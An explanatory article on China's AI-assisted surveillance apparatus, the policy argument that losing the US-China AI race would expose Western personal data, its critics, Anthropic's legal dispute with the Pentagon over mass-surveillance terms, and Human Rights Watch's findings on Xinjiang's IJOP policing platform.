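# Chinese AI surveillance and the argument that the US-China AI race puts Western data within Beijing's reach

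## Background: state surveillance, personal data and the AI rivalry

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population rather than specific suspects. In China, the police and security agencies do this using cameras, phones, internet traffic and official records, and since the 2010s they have used artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data.

Over the same years, the United States and China have come to treat AI as a contest between them. Some American officials, legislators and AI companies argue that if China wins, or if Chinese AI spreads abroad, Beijing will gain data about people in Western countries and apply its domestic surveillance methods to them. It might force foreign companies to disclose the data, collect it through Chinese AI products, steal or buy it, learn more from data it already holds, or obtain it through cooperation with the United States.

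### The four steps of surveillance

Mass surveillance has four steps: collecting records, identifying the people in them, linking the records about each person, and acting on the result. A failure at one step wastes the work before it. A clear photo of a stranger is of little use to the police until they have a name, and the name helps less if the person's file is in another city's database.

AI has made the whole sequence cheaper, though some steps more than others. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustained surveillance at scale.

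Collection means gathering raw data, such as video, phone locations, messages, payments and border crossings. Cheap cameras and smartphones probably did more than AI to cut the cost of collection, but AI removed the need for people to watch the footage.

Identification ties a record to a person. A bank payment already carries a name, but a face in a crowd has to be matched to one. Face-recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person, and then searches a gallery of named photographs for the closest list. Advances in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, made this reliable during the 2010s, as Ryan, Allen and colleagues recount in *The party's AI* (2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They think China's present system would not have been possible without those advances.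 Face recognition was already in wide commercial use before the chatbot boom of the early 2020s.

The software's reliability in practice depends on how many photographs it searches. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search through ten million photographs would turn up about ten wrong people. The operator would need other information, such as where each person was that day, to choose among the matches.

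Linking data connects a camera sighting to a phone record and a hotel booking through a detail they share, such as an identity number, phone number, licence plate or face. Much of the work is tedious because agencies store data in different formats and do not always want to share it. Ryan and colleagues judge that analysing and integrating data across departments and localities is at least as hard as collecting it, and they find that Chinese officials expect AI to solve much of the problem. This is a newer kind of AI, generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code, whereas face recognition only labels what is already there. It can summarise an officer's free-text notes or answer a question that would otherwise require a database specialist. When Ryan and colleagues looked at Chinese city systems in 2025, such uses were still at a fairly early stage.

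Action is what the authorities do with the result, such as visiting or arresting someone, turning them back at the border or deleting a post. Software now does some of this. In Chinese online censorship, AI systems flag and delete banned material within seconds, although companies still hire human reviewers for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks. In predictive policing, software ranks people by assigned risk, and police can then step in before anyone has committed an offence.

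Offline, state action still takes a lot of people. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024), a study of local yearbooks and police manuals, criticizes foreign accounts of Chinese surveillance for focusing on gadgets and overlooking the bureaucracy. People can evade the technology by wearing masks, switching off their phones or wrapping them in foil, or turning up the television to defeat a listening device, and Pei argues that only manpower fills those gaps.

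### Who does the watching in China

No single body controls the surveillance state, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, though the Ministry of Public Security often leads the major projects.

The Communist Party oversees all the agencies. Xi Jinping, its general secretary, set up the Central National Security Commission in 2013 and chairs it. The commission is the highest body for security policy below the top leadership. A separate Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, handles day-to-day coordination. Its members include the heads of the police, the Ministry of State Security, the prosecutors and the supreme court, according to *Security* (2024), Asia Society's guide to these institutions. Provinces and counties have their own small political and legal committees. *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster* (Pei, 2021) found that most county committees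 had an authorised staff of about twenty in the late 2010s. The committees have enough staff to pass down the Party's priorities, vet officials for loyalty and oversee the building of camera networks, but they run no surveillance operations themselves.

The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, oversees provincial departments, which oversee county bureaus, which oversee the police stations that ordinary people deal with. The *Ministry of Public Security 2019 budget* (2019) lists the ministry's functions, including household registration, national identity cards, border inspection and the planning of police technology. The ministry therefore plans the technology and also keeps the registers that make it possible to identify people by their faces.

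The political branch of China's police, called "political security protection" since 2019, does most of the country's domestic political spying. Pei estimates from figures for a few localities that it has only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one full-time employee for every 165. The comparison is rough because the Stasi also worked abroad, but half its staff would still have been one for every 330 people. The Chinese branch manages with so few because it keeps its own officers for special investigations and leaves the routine work to neighbourhood police stations. Local officers recruit informants and keep track of "key individuals", a category that includes petitioners, army veterans and members of banned religious groups.

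The Ministry of State Security, founded in 1983, is China's civilian intelligence service. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) lists its responsibilities as counter-intelligence, political security, some domestic surveillance, and foreign intelligence through human sources and hacking. Inside China, the ministry concentrates on foreigners, people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and dissidents and minorities whom the leadership suspects of having outside support. The police and the ministry sometimes hand cases to each other. Pei describes an activist whom the political police watched until she returned from a trip to Taiwan, when the provincial state security bureau took over. No outsider knows the ministry's size with any confidence. Greitens repeats a figure of 800,000 staff from the historian Calder Walton, who got it from an anonymous FBI official.

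Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved the Ministry of State Security's local offices from provincial government control to the ministry's own chain of command. Another reorganisation followed around 2018. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) argues that the ministry probably now has a bureau for big data and AI, which would draw on surveillance records, information from Chinese technology companies, and hacked and leaked datasets. Part of the evidence is a 2019 recruitment notice for a research unit in Beijing, but the notice does not name the ministry that the unit belongs to.

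Private companies build much of the surveillance system. iFlyTek, which started in 1999 as a voice-recognition company, supplies police, courts and prisons. Baidu, another large Chinese technology company, has built a platform for a Shanghai township that analyses camera footage. Ryan and colleagues warn that both vendors and officials have a motive to exaggerate, because vendors want to look advanced and officials want to appear to be following national policy. A tender or press release is better evidence of what a police force wanted than of what it received.

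The US Department of Justice alleges that both ministries also used an extensive network of private companies to hack targets in the United States and elsewhere while hiding the government's role. In some cases, it alleges, the ministries paid for attacks on specific victims. Companies that do no such work may still have to help, because Chinese law gives the Ministry of State Security broad powers to demand cooperation.

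### Three uses of personal data

Much of the American debate concerns bulk data, meaning records of very many people's locations, health, finances or biometrics (such as fingerprints and face images) that are held or traded as a set. A government can use such a set to train AI models, single out individuals or influence groups, and each use depends on different features of the data.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits a large collection of examples. A face-recognition model needs many photographs, with several of each person, but its developers do not care who the people are. They could swap one million faces for another million and lose nothing, provided the new set was as varied in age, skin colour and lighting. After training, they could delete the photographs and the model would still work.

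Singling out individuals requires data that names them. An intelligence officer hoping to recruit an official with heavy debts wants that official's bank records, and other people's records are useful only for finding them. For this purpose, one accurate file can be more useful than a million anonymous ones. AI may help find the file or link it to others, but an ordinary database query is often enough.

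Influencing groups is closer to advertising. Someone who wants to shift opinion among young voters in one region needs to know what those voters read, share and worry about, and averages are usually enough. They also need a way to reach those voters, which a stolen dataset does not provide.

Writers on the subject tend to move between different uses of data without distinguishing them. An older essay from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, begins from the premise that competition in AI requires large datasets, which is a point about training. It then describes a hypothetical tool that recognises American service members by combining stolen personnel files, location data and faces. The next sentence is about videos on a Chinese-owned app, which analysts might use to identify soldiers who are discontented and open to influence or recruitment. Each of these uses is conceivable,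 but a remedy for one may not address the others. A ban on exporting large image collections could hamper training, but it would not protect an official whose file has already leaked.

An agency can use a face-recognition model trained entirely on pictures of people in China to identify people in Ohio, though perhaps less accurately. It would need a gallery of named foreign faces to search, but no foreign training data.

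### Language models and the state of the rivalry

Since the early 2020s the AI contest between the US and China has centred on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and often images, so that they can answer questions, summarise documents and search through material when asked in ordinary language. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Franzen reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion parameters.

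An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes such models as available for anyone to download, run and build on. A user with enough hardware can run one privately, so nothing the user types has to reach the developer. The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights, and users typically send their requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

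Both governments see leadership in AI as a vital national interest, and China has pledged to lead the world by 2030, as CSET notes. In late 2026 American companies are ahead by a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown only because 29 more days have passed. China leads among models that anyone can download, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo,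 had a lag of 177 days.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese models and adds that they are drastically cheaper to use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after January 2025, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones, probably partly because public questions end up in training data.

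Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

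## The argument that losing the AI race means losing Western data

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made the argument in a July 2024 Washington Post opinion article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian governments and movements use it to "cement and expand their power". Altman wrote that there was "no third option" and that continued American leadership was far from guaranteed.

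Altman made the claim about data in half a sentence. If authoritarian governments take the lead in AI, he wrote, they "will force U.S. companies", and companies elsewhere, to hand over their users' data. In the rest of the sentence, which Axios quotes in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wrote that those governments would use the technology to find new ways to spy on their own citizens or to build cyberweapons for use against other countries. He did not claim there that Beijing would spy on Americans, although the sentence is easy to read that way.

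It also does not explain how Beijing would force companies to hand over data. A government can usually compel a company that has staff, servers or customers on its territory, and China can do that today. For the argument to hold, a Chinese lead in AI would have to give Beijing power over companies with no such presence. American firms might come to run their products on Chinese models or cloud servers, and Beijing might then threaten to cut them off unless they handed over their users' records. That threat could work only if the firms had no alternative. If the best American model were only a few months behind the best Chinese one, most of them could switch.

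Altman wanted four things from Washington: better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and an international body for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The security proposal is meant to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data, and none of the four is a privacy law. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media detected an undertone that the government should trust the AI industry to regulate itself.

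### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, made a much longer case in *2028*, published in May 2026. *2028* begins by arguing that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go. Anthropic writes that powerful AI "may remove that dependency" and allow automated repression on a far greater scale. Its main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies have combined face recognition, biometric collection and monitoring of communications.

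This is a forecast, and there is some reason to doubt it. Pei found that China's political police leave routine work to neighbourhood stations and informants, and AI can replace people who watch footage more easily than officers who visit homes.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, disrupted distillation (Chinese laboratories training their models on the outputs of American ones) and promoted American AI abroad. American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the rules. In the second, the United States has done none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese industry and government adopt AI faster than their American counterparts. The Chinese army's hackers have gained more access to important infrastructure in most countries, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba offer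 cheap models to much of the world, especially poorer countries.

Anthropic's introduction describes the second scenario with Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the detailed version they stay a few months behind. Raschka and Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, roughly that far behind in late 2026. On model quality, the world already resembles Anthropic's bad scenario. If a gap that small is enough to give Beijing Western data, there should be signs of it now.

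The paper says very little about such data. It mentions Chinese hacking of companies and government agencies, and it warns that China's exports of surveillance technology help autocrats elsewhere. It also imagines a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory is first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the Communist Party uses it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic worries that the Huawei and Alibaba data centres give Beijing influence over the countries that rely on them, but does not discuss who could read the records inside. The paper does not mention forcing companies to disclose user data, or what Chinese agencies could learn from the records they already have.

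Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. All three would help Anthropic compete with Chinese companies, though that does not make them wrong. They are measures for keeping the American lead in AI, so they would protect Westerners' data only if that lead did.

### The premises and the five routes

Altman and Anthropic each supply parts of an argument about Western data that neither of them sets out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

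1. A country that leads in AI gains power over foreign companies, foreign users for its products and better tools for hacking.
2. Unless the United States acts, China will take the lead, or come close enough to enjoy the same advantages.
3. The Chinese government would use those advantages to collect personal data about people in the West.
4. AI would let it analyse and act on that data without the large staff that surveillance used to need.
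5. If the United States and its allies lead instead, Western people's data will be safer.

The conclusion is that staying ahead in AI protects Western privacy.

Beijing's willingness to collect the data is the easiest part of the argument to accept, given the hacking that the US Department of Justice alleges. The claim about staff is more doubtful when the targets live abroad. Software might find an indebted official in Ohio, but the Chinese police cannot arrest that person there. Someone still has to approach or threaten the official from a distance, at some risk of exposure.

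Whether a Chinese lead matters depends on how Beijing would get the data. Of five possible routes, only forced disclosure, the one Altman describes, clearly requires China to be ahead. Without a lead, Beijing can compel disclosure only from companies within reach of its law.

A simpler route is the use of Chinese AI. People type personal or business information into a Chinese service, which stores it where Chinese authorities can demand it. R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, raises this worry in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), pointing to the Chinese security regime's "willingness to ingest and retain Western information". Chinese services need customers for this to happen, but a cheap product can win them without being the best. Edelman says American companies have told him privately that they will run Chinese open models,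 despite some discomfort, because the models cost 5% as much as American ones. Since a company can run such models privately, the worry applies much more to apps and hosted services, such as the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, than to downloaded models.

Anthropic's warnings about hacking fall under the route of theft or purchase. A lead in AI would help hackers, because a better model could find more flaws in more software. But they don't need one, since Chinese hackers were stealing foreign records long before language models existed. A lead matters even less for buying data. In February 2023, while Washington was debating a ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, the digital-rights campaigner Evan Greer pointed out that American law at the time allowed Beijing to buy the same information from data brokers, the companies that collect and resell personal records.

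CSET's essay on stolen personnel files describes a hypothetical tool for recognising American service members, which would analyse data China already holds. The tool would need capable AI, but a model some months behind the best would probably be good enough. A longer American lead would delay each improvement in what Chinese analysts could extract from the files, but China would still have them.

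Leakage through cooperation is the claim that joint US-Chinese work, for instance on AI safety, would give Beijing data or methods it could use. Anthropic does not make this claim and supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts when possible. The risk would exist even without a race, and a Chinese lead would, if anything, reduce it, because the Americans would have less to leak.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

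Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it appeared. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded and compares the company's confidence to religious dogma. Ding agrees that AI's effect on surveillance is a real concern, and has written about it for years, but he objects to the inference that authoritarian repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI.

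Ding calls this technological determinism, the belief that a technology causes a political result more or less by itself. He quotes the internet-governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see the same mistake in earlier American hopes that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller think Chinese-style internet infrastructure is just as unlikely to increase repression by governments that are not already authoritarian.

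The charge of determinism also applies to the argument about personal data. Even if China has a strong model, a British hospital's records reach Beijing only if someone at the hospital picks a Chinese supplier or a hacker breaks in, and laws and security rules can prevent either. The charge is weaker against the claim that Beijing would use better tools for hacking, because the Chinese government has already chosen to hack.

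Ding's other main objection is to Anthropic's claim that a new military capability could reach the field "in weeks, not years". He has studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are used across a whole economy, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China also has a poor record of spreading new technology; for example, its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding allows that AI might be different if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work.

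He also mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. This is his weakest point, because moving a forecast back by a year or two is a poor reason to plan for a ten-year delay.

How far the history applies depends on who is using the AI. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month after getting access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A small team of hackers could presumably adopt a new model just as quickly, but a police force that has to connect incompatible databases in hundreds of cities could not. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese cities were still at a fairly early stage with generative AI in 2025. Ding's objection is therefore stronger against the fear of automated mass analysis than against the fear of theft.

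Ding partly concedes the point about hacking. Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities might require a Chinese laboratory to report flaws its model finds to the government. Ding says there is "some validity" to Anthropic's fear that the Party would get first access, although the rules are unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw must be to be reported.

Finally, Ding rejects the choice between an American AI world and a Chinese one because real products mix the two. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it previously offered a version of a DeepSeek model further trained to remove Chinese censorship. Users' questions go to whoever runs the servers, regardless of the nationality of the model's developer. Ding says other futures are more likely than Anthropic's two but doesn't describe any.

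### The race as an argument against privacy law

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, attacked the idea of the race three years before Anthropic's paper. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that companies and national-security figures use the rivalry to resist regulation at home, particularly privacy and competition law.

It gives several examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned that requiring people's consent for face recognition could mean "falling behind Chinese competitors". A photographer captured his notes for a congressional hearing, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American firms back in a global AI race. Twelve former defence officials wrote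 a letter warning against new competition law on national-security grounds. The news outlet Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

Together with Altman's article, this means Congress hears both that America must win the AI race to keep people's data from Beijing and that the need to win rules out protecting that data. A federal privacy law would reduce the amount of data that brokers hold, and so the amount that China or anyone else could buy, whichever country had the better models.

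The AI Now Institute also disputes the idea that China has no privacy rules. China has a growing body of data-protection law, and some Chinese citizens have campaigned against face recognition in residential areas. The experts it cites do not vouch for how well the authorities enforce these laws. Their point is also about companies' freedom to use data, and restricting companies does little to restrain the Ministry of State Security.

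The examples show that lobbyists and others have used the race for their own ends, but the danger they describe could still be real. Anthropic draws a different lesson from the rivalry. It says that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate AI, and that a comfortable lead would give them room to do so. But none of its three recommendations would stop a broker from selling an American's location history.

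The pattern that AI Now described has continued. On the Brookings podcast, host Ryan Hass says the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its push for more energy production and for limits on AI regulation. Edelman thinks the race is more a justification after the fact than the main motive for policy in the United States, but a more genuine motive in China.

### Beijing's reply

Chinese state media answer that the United States is the greater surveillance power. Their favourite evidence is PRISM, a US National Security Agency programme that former contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Under PRISM, the agency obtained emails and other records from American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The law behind it let the agency target foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each one.

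China Daily's *From the PRISM scandal to AI weaponization* (2026), a short item from August, says that this kind of cross-border surveillance "is not history" and that Washington has now added AI to its cyberwarfare tools, but it offers no evidence for the claim about AI. Two months earlier, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accused Washington of inflating a Chinese AI threat to win light regulation and export controls, while saying fairly little about privacy problems at its own AI companies. AI Now makes a similar complaint but accepts that China's surveillance of its own citizens is well documented. Evidence of American spying does not justify Chinese spying, and a European might reasonably object to both.

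PRISM is still relevant to the argument because it is the nearest real example of forced disclosure. The American government could get foreigners' records because people all over the world used services run by companies subject to American law. There is therefore some basis for Altman's idea that technological leadership can lead to access to other countries' data. But that access depended on American jurisdiction over the companies. For China to repeat it, large numbers of Westerners would have to store their data with Chinese companies, so the route to that data would be Westerners' use of Chinese AI. PRISM also weakens the claim that data is safe when a democracy leads, at least for people who are not its citizens.

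### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A more recent test concerns Americans themselves. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the later appeals court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later.

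In response, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The designation is meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. In its appeals court brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), Anthropic replied that Hegseth had found no malicious code and no covert ties to a foreign adversary, only a disagreement over "two narrow contractual restrictions".

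The Pentagon's supporters say the disagreement was about who decides how the military uses a supplier's technology. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument has some merit, because in a democracy elected governments, not companies, usually set the limits on what soldiers may do. But if the law is the only limit, people's privacy depends on how much the law forbids, and AI Now describes the United States as a global outlier for its lack of federal privacy protections.

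Altman partly agreed with each side. Semafor reports that he promised OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". But he also wrote that he was terrified of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. The federal court in California blocked the government's actions in late March and ruled for the company on 27 August, writing of the government's evidence that "The record is slim". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the parallel designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company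 against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The appeals court's order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, nevertheless says that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to authorise the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit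 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Unless it does so again, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

The case counts against the idea that an American lead in AI protects privacy by itself. A leading American laboratory asked the US government to promise not to use the laboratory's model for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government stopped working with it. The dispute did not involve handing over users' data. The department never announced a plan for mass surveillance, but it would not rule one out by contract.

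The comparison with China still favours the United States. Anthropic refused publicly, sued the government and won in one of two courts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to support it in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief of their own. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company fighting the Ministry of State Security in this way. Independent courts and a free press gave Anthropic that chance, and the United States would still have both if its best model were six months behind China's. The promise Anthropic wanted covered only Americans, so its wording would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to watch Canadians.

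## Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that gathers records about the people of Xinjiang and sends officers the names of those to investigate. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, built it after winning a contract for a program to predict terrorism from unusual behaviour. Xinjiang has about 25 million people, roughly half of them Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In 2017 the authorities began detaining these Muslims without trial in "political education" camps. By 2019 the camps held up to a million people, and officials had used IJOP to help choose whom to detain.

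Most of the public evidence about IJOP comes from leaked files and Human Rights Watch, a New York-based campaign group. The group's *China* (2018) was the first public account of the platform.

### The police app

Officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to send information to IJOP and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to reverse engineer it. The organization's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the results. The researchers recreated many of the app's screens and read the source code for others, which showed them what officers had to ask and which alerts they might receive. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not see how often each alert went out or how the central computer chose people.

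IJOP links what it collects to each person's national identity number. Some of the data comes from machines, such as cameras with face recognition and "wifi sniffers" that log the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors", which read the same kind of identifiers from people's phones as they walk through. Officials type in the rest, including height, blood type, car colour, bank account and religious status. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials on regular home visits, partly to collect this information.

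| Records | Where they come from | What counted as suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol purchases | Identity card swiped at the pump | The driver is not the car's registered owner |
| Electricity | Household meters | Using an "unusual" amount |
| Phones | Checkpoints, searches, base stations | Going "off-grid", using someone else's number, having any of 51 listed internet tools |
| Movement | Checkpoints, border records | Leaving one's registered area, staying abroad "too long" |
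| Households | Home visits | More people at home than the family reported |

The 51 tools include WhatsApp, Skype and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic. The app also has a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. Some are obviously related to security, such as people who know how to make explosives. Others are people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm", who have given up their smartphones, or who rarely use their front door and do not socialise with neighbours.

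An officer might also have to investigate someone because of something a relative had done, such as taking out a new phone number. Most of the categories do not mention religion or ethnicity, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system collected data on everyone in the region. But the police did not treat everyone alike. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021), which draws on a police database from Urumqi, the regional capital, found that it had a marker for searching for Uyghurs but none for Han Chinese, the national majority.

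### From an alert to a camp

A local officer receives an alert as an "investigative mission" with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. If the alert is for high electricity use, the officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

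The response is faster at a checkpoint. When the system recognises a listed person by face, identity card or phone, officers receive an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes the case of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington. When she scanned her card and face at the entrance to a shopping mall outside her police precinct in 2019, an alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside.

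Police could keep monitoring people they had cleared. The Intercept describes an IJOP order to investigate a chat group in which someone had offered free travel. Police in Urumqi picked up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but they still confiscated his phone and assigned an official to watch him and visit his home regularly.

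The best figures on how many people flagged by IJOP were detained come from the China Cables, secret government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. According to one of them, a bulletin about a single week in June 2017, IJOP had produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that the names came from four areas of southern Xinjiang, so the figures may not cover the whole region.

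Officials detained about two-thirds of the people on the list, and fewer than 3% faced formal arrest. The instructions were to detain people unless suspicion could be "ruled out", so the detention rate does not show how many were dangerous. According to the bulletin, those not detained included people whom police could not find and dead people whose identity cards someone else was using, which suggests that many escaped detention for reasons other than innocence.

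According to another bulletin, IJOP had listed 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas. It placed 75 of them in China at the time, including 23 Australians, five Canadians, three Americans and two Britons. Officials were to find and investigate as many as possible. This is an early case of Beijing using Western citizens' data for repression, and it required no lead in AI because the applicants had given their details to Chinese consulates. Most of IJOP's other sources, such as the identity cards drivers must swipe to buy petrol, depend on controlling the territory, and China cannot impose such checks in the United States.

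### The Aksu list and the phone searches

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees", which lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. IJOP had flagged one woman on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch called the number, the woman's sister answered.

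The reasons for other detentions include studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after the 1980s and generally untrustworthy. Officials detained one woman because in 2013 she had visited Kashgar and spent a night in Hotan, both cities in Xinjiang. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the people on the list. About four-fifths of that group were detained because of a relative. The rest, perhaps 40 people, had allegedly downloaded or shared banned material themselves. The authorities did not accuse anyone in the group of committing or plotting violence.

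The list covers only people whom officials detained, so it does not show how many others they investigated and released. A second leak covers phone searches in Urumqi, including those that found nothing. Police there had forced residents to install Jingwang Weishi, an app that secretly compared the files on their phones with a list of about 50,000 banned ones. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023), the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found banned files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

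Human Rights Watch emphasises that 57% of the roughly 1,000 different files found were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran. However, only 12% of the flagged phones held such material, while 42% held something violent or gruesome. The researchers could not identify files on 48% of the phones, so the true shares may be higher. Possessing a gruesome video is weak evidence that someone plans violence, and only 4% of the phones held files containing calls for violence.

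### AI, simple rules and manpower

The phone searches used no AI. The app computed a short code, or hash, for each file and looked for it on the police list. Identical files have identical hashes, so a match was almost certainly correct, and the searches were unjust because of what officials had put on the list.

Much of IJOP seems to have been nearly as simple. Human Rights Watch found "if a, then b" rules, such as one that called for an investigation if the person buying petrol was not the car's owner. A programmer could write that rule without machine learning, the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in examples. But the researchers could not see the central system and left open how far it used more advanced methods.

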